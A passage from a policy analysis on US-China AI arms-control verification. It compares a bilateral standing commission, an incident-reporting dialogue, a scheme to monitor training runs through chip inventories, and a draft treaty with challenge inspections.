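The White House may not want to go much further. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, its science and technology director, wrote after the September summit that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". A commission like the SCC should worry him less than a world AI agency would, because it would have only two members and couldn't overrule either. He might still object to the limits it would discuss.

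Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose a standing body modeled on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers discuss safety at sea and in the air. The body would agree on definitions of AI risks and incidents, share information regularly, set up procedures for reporting incidents, and review incidents that occurred. None of these tasks covers compliance, since there is no agreement to comply with. The reviews come closest, because one side could ask the other to explain something that had already happened. The two governments could later add compliance questions, combining both jobs in one body as the SCC did.

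Daley's hypothetical agreement comes closer to what A needs. Each side would have to declare any training run above a certain size. A jointly controlled technical staff would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and other monitoring. If something looked wrong, the staff would ask for managed access, a visit in which the host can hide anything unrelated to the question. The staff could put A's question to B as its own, which might make it sound less like an accusation. But both sides would have to trust the staff, and A would have to decide how much of its intelligence to share with them.

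The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues goes furthest, listing challenge inspections among the ways to find hidden chips and providing for sanctions. An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. If one of them had built the undeclared site, it would sit on the council that discussed the site, so the council might be no better than the SCC at making a reluctant party admit inspectors.
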